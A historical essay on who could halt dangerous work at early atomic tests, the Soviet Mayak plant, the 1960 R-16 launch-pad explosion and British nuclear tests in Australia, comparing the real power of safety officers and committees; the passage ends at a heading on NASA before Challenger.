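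Once Blandy had agreed to stop, Warren's advice carried more weight. On 12 August someone apparently proposed sending people into the largest ships to start the engines and pump out water. The next day Warren signed a memorandum from Blandy's staff refusing the proposal. He was still formally an adviser, but he was now refusing in the admiral's name, which he could do only as long as the admiral let him.

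### The doses before and after the halt

In the first ten days of August, about 220 of the roughly 1,200 badges that Warren's staff issued showed more than the 0.1 R limit. On *Salt Lake City*, the average badge reading exceeded that limit on five of the six days from 4 to 9 August.

The halt was also only partial, since parties still went aboard to recover instruments, survey damage and prepare ships for towing. During the rest of August, about 360 more badges went over the limit, more than in the ten days before the halt. But these were out of about 5,400 badges, a much larger total than before, so the rate fell to roughly one in fifteen.

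The officer in charge of the target ships had asked to continue restoring the *Carteret* and the *Wainwright*. On the advice of the safety section's doctors, that work stopped on 18 August and the crews went home two days later because of possible overexposure.

Leaving the ships alone would have been dangerous too, because many still held ammunition that was deteriorating in the tropical heat. The commanders judged it safer to remove the ammunition in 1946 than to wait for the radioactivity to fade. From early September, teams at Kwajalein took about 1,036 tons off some 35 ships in 45 days, without a serious injury. They wore breathing apparatus and special clothing, and could work below decks for only about half an hour before they needed air. Almost 700 people wore badges at Kwajalein that autumn, and only five had recorded totals of 1 R or more, though some of the records have gaps. Slower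 work with better equipment could evidently go ahead on ships that had been too dangerous to scrub in August.

The highest total on anyone's badges at Crossroads was 3.72 R, recorded for a monitor. This is far below the 60 R at which the Army would have considered evacuating people near Trinity, but the badges measured beta radiation poorly and did not measure what people had breathed in or swallowed. William Myers, one of the monitors, wrote to Warren a few weeks after Baker that he did not believe anyone had suffered permanent injury, but that many had probably received more radiation than the instruments recorded.

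Warren wrote in 1966 that the bomb's special hazards had injured no one. He could not have known this, because nobody had seriously tried to find people with harmful internal doses. IEER called the safety effort "grossly negligent". That charge is easier to support for the planning than for Warren's conduct in August, when he was the main person trying to stop the work.

### Why the third shot never happened

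The Navy had planned to hold a third test, Charlie, deep underwater in 1947. On 7 August 1946, the day Warren asked Blandy to end decontamination, Groves recommended that the Joint Chiefs of Staff cancel it.

Groves opposed the third test, Charlie, for reasons other than safety. He thought that the military had learned what it needed from Able and Baker, and that a deep explosion would show little harm to crews because the water would absorb the radioactivity. Assembling another bomb would also take people away from weapons research at Los Alamos. Blandy disagreed, but the Joint Chiefs postponed Charlie indefinitely, accepting that it would interfere with work at Los Alamos and that the first two tests had met the main objectives.

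Cancelling the test did more to prevent future exposure than anything Warren could order, because it avoided another contaminated lagoon and removed the reason for cleaning ten of the ships. The Joint Chiefs stopped the test because Groves wanted the scarce experts for something else, so the cancellation was not a success for the safety staff.

### A separate safety command

For Operation Sandstone, a series of atomic tests in the Pacific in 1948, the planners gave the radiation staff their own command, Task Group 7.6. The group's report on its preparations, *Operational Report Phases A and B* (1948), called this an improvement on Crossroads. Colonel James Cooney, an Army doctor, was the radiological safety officer on the task force's staff. His duties left him no time to run the safety group, so Navy Captain Frank Winant commanded it.

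The group prepared more carefully than Warren had been able to. Its planners chose most of the monitors from the best graduates of the military's radiation safety schools and drew up a list of about 900 instruments before anyone sailed. Anyone who would work near radioactive material needed a medical examination, including blood counts, before leaving the United States.

None of this gave the safety staff a veto over the tests. The task force commander remained responsible for radiation safety, and a monitor still only advised the leader of a working party. Winant's job was to carry out safety policy and coordinate the work without "needlessly" holding up the operation.

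David Lilienthal, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, asked that the scientific director be allowed to set separate rules for the commission's own staff in some critical tests. The safety staff objected, and the Joint Chiefs sided with them. By objecting, the safety staff defended the authority of a commander they might one day need to oppose, but they also prevented the scientists from granting themselves a looser limit.

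Cooney did gain a veto over some individual doses. The normal limit was still 0.1 R a day, but people on certain urgent missions could receive up to 3 R. Task Group 7.6 reports that each such mission needed the personal approval of both Cooney and Darol Froman, the test's scientific director. Any dose above 3 R needed the commander's approval. As safety officer, Cooney could therefore keep a person out of a dangerous area, but the commander still decided whether to fire the bomb.

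### Transfers at a plutonium plant

The power to remove people matters more in a factory than at a test, because a factory exposes its workers every day. The Soviet Union started the first reactor at its plutonium plant in the southern Urals, later known as Mayak, in June 1948. The plant made the plutonium for the bomb the country tested in August 1949. Many of the plant's early workers received far larger doses than any badge recorded at Bikini, and two of its physicians, Angelina Guskova and Grigory Baisogolov, described chronic radiation sickness, an illness that develops over months or years of exposure.

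A doctor who diagnoses this illness needs to get the patient away from radiation, which means a transfer to other work if the plant keeps running. The plant's archives and Guskova's own writings might show how often Mayak's doctors obtained transfers and whether a manager could refuse one. Even many transfers would not prove that the doctors had any power over production.

Suppose a job gives whoever does it 0.5 R a day, and the doctors transfer each worker at 50 R. Each worker then lasts 100 days, so over 1,000 working days ten people share the 500 R that one person would otherwise have received. The transfers greatly reduce the danger of radiation sickness, because 500 R could make one person gravely ill, while 50 R spread over months would probably make few of the ten ill. But if the risk of cancer rises in proportion to the dose, the expected number of cancers among the ten workers is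 the same as it would have been for the one.

The plant gets its plutonium in both cases. Transfers can protect workers from sickness while keeping production going, since a plant that rotates its workers does not have to fix the job that is harming them. Transfers restrain managers only when replacements run short, and a manager with too few trained chemists then has a reason to refuse a transfer or bring a worker back early.

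## Whether rules bind the senior officer: the Soviet R-16 explosion

Clearing a danger zone is simpler than transferring workers after a blood test, because nobody has to make a diagnosis and the work can go ahead on time. In 1960 the Soviet missile range at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan, now Baikonur, had a rule that people without an essential task should leave the launch pad when crews fueled a missile. The range's officers did not enforce it against their superior, Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin. On 24 October an engine on a fueled R-16 missile ignited while he was at the pad, and the fire killed him and dozens of others.

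Soviet newspapers reported that Nedelin had died in a plane crash and mentioned no other victims. The official Soviet media published nothing more until 1989, when the magazine *Ogonyok* described the explosion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Reveal Details of ’60 Launch-Pad Disaster*. Most details come from memoirs that survivors and colleagues published decades later, and the memoirs disagree about who proposed what.

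### The State Commission

The R-16 was an intercontinental missile from Mikhail Yangel's design bureau. The Soviet Union already had one such missile, the R-7, but it took more than 20 hours to prepare for launch. Smithsonian magazine's *The Nedelin Disaster*, which draws on the memoirs of the rocket designer Boris Chertok, gives July 1961 as the original date for the R-16's first flight. Nedelin moved the flight up so that it would take place before 7 November, the anniversary of the Bolshevik Revolution.

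In the Soviet Union, a temporary State Commission ran a new missile's flight tests and decided whether to launch. RussianSpaceWeb's *Nedelin's disaster* gives the membership list for the R-16 commission, which had 18 names and was signed by the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. Eight members were designers, six were officers and four were government officials, and none held a post concerned mainly with safety.

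| Person | Post | Seat on the commission | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitrofan Nedelin | Commander of the Strategic Missile Forces | Chairman | Killed |
| Mikhail Yangel | Chief designer of the R-16 | Deputy chairman and technical manager | Survived |
| Konstantin Gerchik | Commander of the range | Deputy chairman | Badly burned |
| Boris Konoplev | Chief designer of the control system | Member | Killed |
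| A. I. Sokolov | Head of the research institute NII-4 | Member | Left before the explosion |
| R. M. Grigoryants | Head of the range directorate testing the R-16 | None | Killed |
| S. D. Titov | Department chief at the range | None | Injured |

At Trinity, any one of four people could call off the test. No such rule appears in the accounts of the R-16 explosion. People made proposals to the commission, and its chairman also commanded the officers who ran the range.

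### Why crews could not safely repair a fueled missile

The R-16 burned a fuel called UDMH with an oxidizer made from nitric acid and nitrogen tetroxide. The two liquids ignite on contact, so the engine needed no spark. They can also be stored at ordinary temperatures, which made the missile quicker to prepare than one that used liquid oxygen. But if a valve opened at the wrong moment and let them meet, that alone would start a fire. Both liquids were also poisonous and corrosive.

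Membranes blocked the pipes between the tanks and the engines. Before launch, small explosive charges were supposed to burst the membranes and let the propellants run down to the pumps. After that, only valves kept the propellants out of the combustion chamber, and the propellants began to eat away at the seals. O. S. Boltenko, a Baikonur veteran writing for KPI, a technical university in Kyiv, puts the life of a fueled R-16 at 24 hours. According to RussianSpaceWeb, the rocket could last no more than two days after the membranes had burst.

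*The Nedelin Catastrophe*, an essay by Lorenzo von Matterhorn on a rocketry forum, quotes Chertok at length and describes a second safety rule besides clearing the pad. Crews were supposed to make repairs and changes only when the tanks were empty. An electrician who sends current down the wrong wire in an empty missile learns that the wiring is faulty, but the same mistake in a fueled missile may start the engine.

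Draining the missile would have been hard too. The crews had no procedure for it, and the missile would have needed an overhaul before it could be launched. Boltenko writes that it would have had to go back to the factory for new seals, and that preparing a second missile would have taken at least a month. The crews were fueling an R-16 for the first time, and they lacked practice because Yangel had decided against giving them a model to train on.

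### The decision to repair it anyway

The crews filled the tanks on 23 October. Nedelin, Yangel and about 150 other people stayed on the pad. Around the time fueling ended, someone noticed a leak of about 142 to 145 drops a minute. The technical managers judged the leak acceptable as long as it was contained, and assigned soldiers from a chemical unit to deal with it.

At about 6 p.m. the crew sent a command to burst the oxidizer membranes in the missile's upper stage. They had no instrument to confirm that a membrane had burst, so technicians in the dark tail compartment listened for the sound without gas masks, which would have muffled it. Because of a fault in the control panel, the command burst the fuel membranes in the lower stage instead. Soon afterward, explosive charges on the valves of a lower-stage engine went off without a command. The missile's electrical power distributor also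 failed, and late that evening engineers found that the insulation on some wires had melted.

By then the commission had good evidence that a command could reach the wrong stage and that a charge could fire without any command. It still had to choose between draining the missile and repairing it with the tanks full.

Titov, a lieutenant colonel, recommended draining the missile and returning it to the factory. According to Lorenzo von Matterhorn, none of the more senior people who knew he was right supported him. Nedelin reportedly replied, "We'll modify the missile on the launch pad. The nation is waiting for us!"

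Titov may not have been alone. Gerchik later claimed that his team had proposed draining the missile and was refused. NOVA Online's *Mishaps of the Space Age* also reports that "workers" suggested this and Nedelin refused. These accounts could describe the same event, since Titov ran a department at Gerchik's range and may have spoken for the team. In that case, a department chief had to make the argument to a marshal, even though his commander, Gerchik, was the commission's deputy chairman.

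Boltenko gives Nedelin a smaller part. Boltenko writes that the technical managers themselves proposed replacing the charges without draining the missile, and that the military agreed. The commission then accepted the greater risk of replacing the power distributor while the missile was full and some of its membranes had burst. If Boltenko is right, Nedelin only had to side with the missile's designers against a department chief, which was much easier than overruling the designers.

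According to some reports, Nedelin shouted that there would be no chance to drain a missile in a nuclear war. That was a good reason to want a missile that could survive rough handling. But the crews were there to find faults in the first test missile and had just found several, so it didn't justify treating that missile as if it were already that robust.

The program had little reason to hurry, even by its own schedule. A month's delay would have missed the anniversary, but a launch in late November or December would still have been more than six months ahead of the original plan. The commission still moved the launch to 7 p.m. on 24 October. If Boltenko was right that the seals had a 24-hour limit, the new launch time was already past it.

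### How the engine started

The crews worked through the night. *Ogonyok* reported that they removed hatches and did welding work on the fully fueled missile, and called this "one of the gravest violations of safety precautions".

Before the launch, the commission's members gathered on a viewing terrace about 800 meters from the pad. When they heard of another half-hour delay, Nedelin had himself driven to the missile to find out what was wrong. The Kremlin had called him at least twice that day to ask when it would fly. His subordinates followed him, and Gerchik sent for a chair for the marshal and a couch for the other officials. Nedelin sat 15 to 20 meters from the rocket.

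One of the remaining jobs was to return a switch called the program current distributor to zero. The switch turned on the missile's systems in order, and after a series of tests the crew had left it in the position it would reach after launch. RussianSpaceWeb reports that staff in the control bunker found the wrong setting late in the preparations. In Boltenko's account, the commission knew about it that afternoon and chose to reset it half an hour before launch, without considering that the battery would already be connected.

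The reset was dangerous because of the order in which the crews did three things:

1. About an hour before the explosion, they burst the upper stage's membranes by hand, using a separate power source because they no longer trusted the control panel. Only one valve now kept the propellants out of the upper engine.
2. They had also connected the missile's own batteries, perhaps early because they worried about the cold. The switch could now send live commands.
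3. At about 6:45 p.m., someone in the bunker moved the switch back toward zero. On the way it passed a position that opened the valve and started the upper engine. The designers had included this command as a backup for use in flight.

The switch's movement ignited the upper engine only because the missile had battery power. The engine's flame burned through the tanks of the lower stage, and more than 120 tons of propellant caught fire. About 250 people were near the missile. Some died on the service platforms, and others got stuck in melting tar as they ran.

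### Who could have stopped the work

Gerchik and Grigoryants had a rule to enforce, but RussianSpaceWeb concludes that neither could enforce it in front of Marshal Nedelin. Gerchik could have told Nedelin to leave or the crews to stop, but Nedelin could have countermanded either order. An appeal to Moscow was unlikely to help because Moscow was asking about the delay. Gerchik was standing beside the missile, checking the leak, when the engine fired.

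The rule still applied to people of lower rank. In *Disaster at the Cosmodrome*, Oberg (1990) describes a man whom Nedelin himself ordered off the pad once his work was done. By another account, an engineer the crews needed, who was carrying the only available draft of the missile's wiring diagram, could not get permission to enter. Nedelin's presence also drew people the crews did not need. Evgeny Ostashev, who tested a different rocket, came to the pad to get Nedelin's signature on some papers and died there.

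Grigoryants was responsible for the tests and was passing the pressure from above on to the crew, so it would be too generous to describe him simply as a safety officer whom his superior had silenced. Shortly before the explosion, the head of the missile crew, A. S. Matrenin, complained that Grigoryants was putting enormous pressure on him and constantly rushing him.

Sokolov, a general on the commission, suggested that Nedelin move away from the missile. Nedelin called him a coward. Sokolov took offense and left for Moscow, which probably saved his life but did not slow the work.

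Yangel seems to have had the best chance of getting a delay. Minutes before the explosion, he left the pad for a cigarette with several colleagues. According to Chertok's memoirs, as RussianSpaceWeb reports them, two of the colleagues hoped to persuade him to postpone the launch again, so they evidently thought he still could. As technical manager, he had the authority to argue that the missile was unfit, and Nedelin would have found it harder to dismiss him than to dismiss Titov. But Yangel wanted to show Khrushchev what his bureau could do, and he had sent the missile to the range in September with many technical problems unsolved.

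Nedelin's closest associates defended his decision to go to the pad as a sign of dedication. They have a point, since he took the same risk as the soldiers he was hurrying. Other veterans said he distracted the crews and made the pad less safe. His courage also made it harder for anyone else to leave, as Sokolov found. A better defense is that the whole commission decided to repair the missile, perhaps at its engineers' suggestion. That would spread the blame, but Nedelin still chaired the commission and ignored the rule about clearing the pad.

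Five of the R-16 commission's 18 members died in the explosion, including its chairman and the designer of the control system. Program leaders may take too many risks because other people will suffer most of the consequences, but that does not explain the R-16 well, since these members had a very strong personal interest in avoiding an explosion. They seem to have badly underestimated how likely it was, and nobody who disagreed had the power to make them wait.

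### The deaths and Brezhnev's inquiry

Officials at the range signed a list a few days later with 74 dead, 57 of them military and 17 civilian, and 49 injured. RussianSpaceWeb adds 16 people who died of their injuries and two soldiers whose bodies turned up outside the site, which gives

74 + 16 + 2 = 92.

Oberg reached a similar figure on a visit in 1990. He counted 54 names on the local memorial, and his guide thought that about 40 more of the dead had been sent home for burial. *День, когда ракеты не взлетают*, a 2025 www1.ru article based on information from the Russian space agency, gives a lower figure of 78 dead, while Chertok put the number higher, at 126. Lorenzo von Matterhorn's figure of at least 150 looks too high, and may come from assuming that nearly everyone close to the missile died. The estimate of 92 is the easiest to check because it starts from a list of names.

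Khrushchev sent Leonid Brezhnev, then the Soviet head of state, to investigate with a group of experts. They found that the managers had been overconfident about the missile's safety and had made decisions without proper analysis. They identified the direct cause as a flaw in the control system that let the upper engine's valve open during preparations. They found that resetting the switch before connecting the batteries could have prevented the fire.

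Brezhnev said that his commission would punish nobody, because "all guilty had been punished already". Its members included a first deputy minister of defense and the head of the state committee for defense technology. Nedelin had been a deputy minister in the same ministry, and Lev Grishin, a deputy head of the state committee, was dying of burns he had received at the pad. The investigators therefore had some reason to prefer a technical explanation.

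They recommended more tests of the control system, a review of the order of launch preparations, and better safety measures. They also wanted the pad repaired within 10 to 15 days and testing resumed in November. None of the recommendations that RussianSpaceWeb lists would have given a range commander the authority to send a marshal away.

The next R-16 launch took place on 2 February 1961, 101 days after the explosion. Boltenko calls it a success and Lorenzo von Matterhorn calls it a failure. Either way, the attempt to save at least a month had led to a delay of more than three months and the deaths of many of the people who knew the missile best.

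### The rules after 1960

After the explosion, the range introduced strict controls on what each person near a rocket could do on launch day, according to the Russian emergencies ministry's notice *День, когда не стартуют ракеты на Байконуре* (МЧС России, 2024). The range also got a new military fire team that December, according to the ministry's Baikonur branch in *В Байконуре почтили память ракетчиков* (МЧС России, 2023).

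On 23 October 1963, a crew spilled kerosene while fueling a training version of another missile, the R-9A, in an underground silo. The oxygen in the silo rose to about one and a half times the permitted level. The next day, exactly three years after the R-16 explosion, the crew found a dead light bulb at the entrance to a telemetry room. When they changed it, a spark lit the kerosene vapor, and the fire killed seven soldiers and one civilian.

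The ministry's 2023 and 2024 notices both say the fire happened despite the new controls. But МЧС России's *24 октября* (2025) describes the strict safety system as a response to both accidents, so it is unclear how much of it existed in 1963. Either way, the fire is weak evidence about whether the new rules could have restrained a marshal, because none of these accounts mentions a senior officer hurrying the crew. The people who changed the bulb apparently had a reason to be there, so keeping visitors away would not have saved them. They needed a rule that closed the silo until someone had checked the air, and someone to enforce it.

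Fatal accidents also continued at Plesetsk, a launch site in northern Russia. In 1973 nine people died there while preparing to drain a Kosmos-3M rocket after a failed launch. This suggests that Titov's advice to drain the R-16 would also have carried some risk, though the range could have done it with far fewer than 250 people nearby. In 1980 another 48 people died during preparations to launch a Vostok-2M. According to www1.ru, a design flaw and violations of safety procedures caused that explosion, much the same causes as in 1960.

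One lasting rule is that Russian launch sites do no launches or other high-risk work on 24 October, a day of remembrance for the dead. Planners can schedule around that date years ahead, but a range commander who wants to clear a pad usually has to do it at a much less convenient time.

### Refusing the missile before it reached the pad

The armed forces had an earlier chance to stop the R-16. Chertok wrote that Yangel and "military acceptance", the inspectors who checked hardware for the armed forces, "committed a fundamental error by clearing the missile for flight-tests". He wrote that everyone already knew the mechanism for bursting the membranes was unreliable. His criticism makes sense only if the inspectors could have withheld their approval. That would have been a stronger power than Titov's, since he could only make recommendations.

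Chertok does not seem to have thought the inspectors lacked information. The defect was known, and veterans of the range agreed that the missile gave trouble from the day testing began there, on 26 September. Military and civilian specialists tested it until late each evening, and workers supervised by the factory modified it overnight. The inspectors may have expected the range to fix whatever the factory had missed, or been reluctant to reject a missile that the commander of the Strategic Missile Forces wanted by November.

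A refusal in September would still have been much easier to carry out than one in October. The tanks were empty then, so the factory could have replaced the membrane mechanism without draining propellant or endangering a crew. By the time Titov spoke up, the missile was full of corrosive propellant, the crews had no procedure for draining it, and following his advice meant delaying the launch by at least a month.

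## Who holds the veto and what they know: British nuclear tests in Australia

Nobody outside the R-16 program could forbid the launch, but from 1955 a committee of Australian scientists could forbid British atomic tests in Australia, because Britain had promised not to fire without the committee's agreement. Britain exploded twelve bombs there between 1952 and 1957, on the Monte Bello Islands off the west coast and at two desert sites in South Australia, Emu Field and Maralinga. The committee existed for the last nine, and it agreed to at least four that an inquiry later judged should not have gone ahead when they did.

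That inquiry was the Royal Commission into British Nuclear Tests in Australia, which questioned surviving scientists and read British files. Its three members, McClelland, Fitch and Jonas, reached a separate verdict on each test series in *The Report of the Royal Commission into British Nuclear Tests in Australia* (1985).

| Series | Could the Australian scientists refuse? | Did they know enough? | Finding on the firings |
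|---|---|---|---|
| Totem, 1953 | No formal veto | No | The first of two shots went off in winds that a British study had warned against |
| Mosaic, 1956 | Yes | No | The British fired in a hurry, in marginal weather |
| Buffalo, 1956 | Yes | Yes | Three shots broke the agreed conditions, and a fourth contaminated the base |
| Antler, 1957 | Yes | Yes | Fallout from the last of three shots exceeded the limit |
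| Minor trials, 1953–63 | No | Often not | The plutonium experiments should never have taken place at Maralinga |

### From assurances to a veto

In June 1953, four months before the Totem tests, the physicists Leslie Martin and Ernest Titterton assured Prime Minister Robert Menzies in writing that any risk to health from fallout was "impossible". Martin was the government's defence scientific adviser. Titterton was a British-born professor at the Australian National University who had worked on the first atomic bombs at Los Alamos. The planning document put the power of the explosions at only about half what it turned out to be. Three decades later, Titterton told the Royal Commission he had assumed Menzies would know that "impossible" was not meant literally.

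The British fired the first Totem bomb on 15 October in winds that their own study, Report A32, had shown would produce too much fallout. They had set their firing criteria without considering the people living downwind at Wallatinna and Welbourn Hill. Aboriginal people there described a black mist passing over them. McClelland and colleagues believed their accounts and thought the mist might have made some of them temporarily ill.

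The Australian government set up the Atomic Weapons Tests Safety Committee in mid-1955. Martin chaired it, and Titterton was a member. Its job under the charter was to examine British safety information and advise the prime minister. This role was formally advisory, and the committee's veto came from the two governments' public statements. In February 1956 a British minister told the House of Commons that a bomb would go off only when the scientific director and the Australian committee "agree that conditions are safe" (Hansard, 1956).

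A public promise can strictly limit a program, but the people who have to obey it may not know about it. When the committee boarded HMS *Narvik* for the first Mosaic shot in May 1956, the operation's commander, Commodore Martell, had instructions that the final decision was his. He was surprised to learn that the Australians could veto the shot.

### Mosaic: a veto without the facts

In the Mosaic tests, the British added light elements to an atomic bomb as a step toward a hydrogen bomb. They chose the Monte Bello Islands partly because they expected Australia to reject such a large explosion at Maralinga, according to the Bureau of Meteorology's *Memories of the Bureau, 1946 to 1962*. Maralinga was also still under construction. But the weather was worse for testing at the islands, where the wind often blew toward the mainland and few days were safe for firing.

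William Penney, who led Britain's bomb designers, told the ship by cable that the Australians could see the outside of the device but no significant details of its design. He advised making only "minor concessions". The committee therefore could not check how powerful the bomb was likely to be. Power affects how high the cloud rises and which winds carry it, so the committee could predict the wrong fallout pattern even with a correct weather forecast.

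The veto gave the members some influence. Between the two shots, a British official complained that the scientific director, Charles Adams, was in "considerable difficulty" with them and had to accept very restrictive weather limits to win their agreement. The members also got more information for the second shot, in June.

They were much less demanding when they reported to their own government. Their chairman told the minister for supply that conditions for the second shot had been ideal for the mainland's safety. McClelland and colleagues called this statement "grossly misleading and irresponsible". Parts of both clouds crossed the mainland, although the fallout there stayed below the limit.

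The government had instructed the committee that no bomb should go off unless conditions were right. If the members reported any danger afterward, they would be admitting that they had failed, so they had a reason to be reassuring. A committee with a veto shares the blame for whatever it approves, which can make it a poor source of information about what went wrong.

### Who chose the members

In March 1955 Australian officials sent London five names for the committee and waited for British comments before approaching anyone. The British had no objection but insisted on security vetting, so they could reject anyone who was going to check their work. They wanted the United States to share nuclear secrets with them again, and a leak in Australia could have ruined that.

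Menzies wanted members whom the public would trust to protect its interests and who had no apparent stake in the tests' success. Titterton did not fit that description, because he had joined the British team for Hurricane, Britain's first test, in 1952 at Penney's request.

The best-known absentee was Mark Oliphant, a leading nuclear physicist and Titterton's superior at the university. According to an unsigned file note, Martin thought it undesirable to invite Oliphant after talking to Titterton, who said Penney would not accept him. Penney testified that he had been told Oliphant was a security risk, but said he did not believe it.

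Oliphant may not have been harder to convince. Roff (2023), in *‘Truth Is the Daughter of Time, Not of Authority’*, reports a 1993 interview in which he said that people he respected had faith in the tests, "so I accepted it". British vetting may not have kept out anyone who would have vetoed a test, but it meant that nobody could join the committee without the approval of the government that the committee was supposed to check.

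### How the committee and Penney decided to fire

For the Buffalo series at Maralinga, the committee had better information. By late June 1956 Penney had told it the expected power and height of each explosion, and the British also let its members know how much nuclear material each bomb contained. The Australian cabinet approved the program on 4 September. The main conditions were:

- Fallout had to stay below a limit called Level A wherever Aboriginal people were likely to be. The committee set this lower than it would have for white residents, because many Aboriginal people wore little clothing and slept on the ground.
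- More than 100 miles from the site, no area could receive fallout at that limit from more than one shot.
- There could be no forecast of rain except in remote areas, taken to mean at least 500 miles away.

Before each shot, Australian forecasters predicted the rain and the winds at different heights. The scientists used the wind forecasts and the bomb's expected power to estimate where the fallout would land. Penney, as trials director, and the safety committee each had to judge whether the predicted fallout was safe. The government wanted the whole committee to decide, not just two or three members, so the committee asked for rooms for six at Maralinga and its own telephone and vehicles. The surviving records do not show whether one member could have blocked a shot, as at Trinity.

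The committee could withhold its agreement if the predicted fallout exceeded a limit, without having to prove that a particular person would fall ill. The crews would then wait for better weather.

Penney also expected the British to obey a refusal. On 21 September, with members of the Australian parliament already at Maralinga to watch, he called off the first shot before the Safety Committee had used its veto. He cabled London that he had done so to avoid a "last minute fight with Safety Committee undoubtedly ending with their veto". He did not want to endanger Britain's future use of the range, which depended on Australian goodwill.

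### One Tree, six days later

The first Buffalo bomb, One Tree, exploded on 27 September. Bad weather had delayed it by fifteen days, according to the Imperial War Museums' description of a film about the test. The August plan had given its power as 16 kilotons (16,000 tons of TNT).

McClelland and colleagues found that the fallout predicted before the firing already broke the conditions that the committee had proposed and the cabinet had approved. Unexpected winds therefore cannot explain the decision to fire. The cloud also rose higher than predicted, reaching 37,500 feet instead of 27,900, according to LABRATS, a campaign group for people affected by nuclear tests. Monitors later measured fallout above Level A beyond the mining town of Coober Pedy. The fallout also exceeded a second limit, Level B, in areas where Aboriginal people could be expected to live.

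Nobody can say with confidence why the committee agreed, because the Royal Commission found no records of the committee's meetings at the major tests. Its members may have read the forecasts differently than the commissioners did 29 years later. They may also have been tired of waiting. Newspapers and politicians were treating the delay as evidence that the tests were very dangerous, so each postponement made the program look worse.

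The next shot, Marcoo, followed within two weeks. Forecasters expected rain within 250 miles, half the permitted distance, and some fell within 100 miles. Kite, the third shot, slightly contaminated the village where the test staff lived. Before Breakaway, the last shot, fallout above Level A was predicted more than 100 miles away. Breakaway's fallout also overlapped with an earlier shot's, though the committee had specifically asked the cabinet to make sure the British understood that this must not happen.

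Agreeing on limits beforehand did not prevent these firings, apparently because the committee was willing to go ahead when the predictions broke them.

The commissioners still thought that the committee had enough information to advise on Buffalo. That was probably true of the bombs, but the authorities knew far less about who lived downwind. They had chosen Maralinga on the false assumption that its traditional owners no longer used the land. They discouraged and ignored reports of people being seen there, and MacDougall, the only experienced patrol officer, had just two untrained colleagues to help him search. After the Buffalo tests, an Aboriginal family, the Milpuddies, walked into a contaminated area, and the commissioners could not rule out that this had harmed them.

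### Antler: the committee sets its own limit

Titterton became chairman of the committee in 1957, before the Antler series. The British first proposed up to six shots, with yields of up to 80 kilotons and some of the bombs hung from balloons. The committee would not consent until it knew more about the larger explosions and the balloons. It also said it would refuse any firing if there was the slightest chance the cloud would pass near Adelaide.

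The warning about Adelaide was the committee's firmest recorded threat to refuse, but it was more about politics than safety. A scientist named Marston had caused a public controversy over fallout after the third Buffalo shot, and the committee described the weather pattern that prompted the warning as a political problem. It seems to have been more willing to refuse when fallout might reach voters in a city than when it might reach people in the desert.

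Britain fired only three Antler bombs, of 1, 6 and 25 kilotons, probably because its hydrogen bomb tests in the Pacific had gone well. The committee therefore deserves little credit for the smaller program.

For Antler, the committee also set the limit on fallout, which was about twice as high as the one for Buffalo. It calculated the limit from a dose to people that a separate advisory body had approved. The first two shots met the limit, but the third exceeded it, giving a total dose above 0.5 roentgens at the edge of the inhabited zone. The limit was not strict by modern standards, but the Army's threshold for evacuating people near Trinity had been at least 120 times as high.

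### Plutonium without a veto

Britain also carried out nearly 600 smaller experiments at Maralinga, which it called minor trials. Most used ordinary explosives to test parts of bombs. The committee could advise on them but had no veto, and no Australian was present at the firing sites. The Australian government could still have refused permission, but it relied on the committee's advice, which in practice often meant Titterton's.

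In February 1959, a British official reported that Titterton had agreed in principle to that year's trials "even though he had no details". A week later, officials told Menzies that Titterton had agreed, and Menzies approved the trials by writing "yes" on the memorandum.

Titterton was more open when the British decided that summer to burn plutonium. He took the proposal to his committee and told the minister for supply that the experiments would use plutonium. The committee asked for the results and wanted the test site placed so that no material could escape the restricted area. But nobody seems to have considered what plutonium, which has a half-life of 24,000 years, would do to the range itself.

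Titterton was much less open about Vixen B in 1960. In these trials the British set off the explosives around a bomb's nuclear core, simulating an accident, and a small nuclear reaction was possible. British officials visited Titterton privately to ask how to get the trials approved. He advised them that Australia's existing approval covered the trials, and they agreed with him to "avoid formal communications on these contentious experiments".

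This nearly worked, but in May the board that managed Maralinga complained that it knew too little to recommend the trials. In July an official in the prime minister's department suggested that Martin, who no longer chaired the committee, should see the details. Titterton warned the British that Martin would insist on written information. He also suggested making it clear that the nuclear yield would be zero, although the British safety statement said that a reaction was possible in some rounds. Nobody wrote up the minutes of six committee meetings between late January and late August that year.

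The board had no veto either, but its questions delayed the trials because the work could not start without government approval. Australia agreed on 1 September after receiving more information. From then on, proposals also went to two defence advisers.

The twelve Vixen B experiments used 22.2 kilograms of plutonium. About 20 kilograms probably ended up in burial pits, and the rest lay scattered across the range. The Royal Commission attributed most of the radioactive contamination left at Maralinga to the Vixen trials.

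McClelland and colleagues wrote that the watchers had the power to prevent the minor trials and "should have been considerably harder to convince". That description fits the government better than the committee, which formally had no such power. But ministers could not easily have been more sceptical if their own expert was helping the British avoid their questions.

### Was the commission fair?

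Lorna Arnold, who wrote the British official history of the tests, gave the test teams more credit for their care than the commissioners did. The commission's findings partly support her. It judged the radiation limits for test staff reasonable by the standards of the time, the precautions for servicemen at Mosaic generally adequate, and the safety arrangements for participants at Buffalo well planned. There were bad exceptions, such as the aircrews who flew through the first Totem cloud without proper instructions or protective clothing. But the British usually took the most care of people under their own command, whom they could equip, monitor and move. The veto mattered more to people outside the base, for whom the evidence of care is weaker.

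Roff, who has studied the health of test veterans, argues that the commission made Titterton a scapegoat and so let Menzies off too lightly. Titterton testified that Menzies had asked him in 1952 both to help Penney's team and to look after Australian interests. Newspapers reported at the time that Titterton would have a scientific role at the test. Arnold wrote that Penney wanted him for his expertise in telemetry, the remote transmission of measurements, though she conceded that many people were bound to find his position ambiguous.

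Roff argues persuasively that Menzies knew about Titterton's connections in 1952 and chose him anyway, so it is hard to describe the government as simply a victim of a British plant. This does not excuse Titterton for advising the British, eight years later, on how to avoid his own government's questions over Vixen B. Menzies and his ministers share the blame, since they could have demanded details much sooner.

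Appointing Titterton also had practical advantages. At Mosaic the Australians often got answers only if they knew what to ask, and few people in Australia knew as much about bombs as he did. The British also trusted him with information they might have kept from a stranger. But the Australian government could have used his knowledge without relying on his judgment, by putting him on the committee as a technical expert and giving the chair to someone else. It could also have insisted on having the facts in writing, as Martin did in 1960.

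Anyone assessing a veto should therefore ask who chose its holder, whether the program could reject a candidate, what the holder is allowed to see, whether colleagues can see it too, and whether the holder has ever refused. A lack of refusals may not mean the veto is weak, because a program that expects a refusal may back down first, as Penney did on 21 September. But an effective veto should at least leave some postponed dates, changed plans or written objections. For One Tree, the committee left no record of whether anyone objected.

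## Reporting lines, staff and money: NASA's safety offices before Challenger

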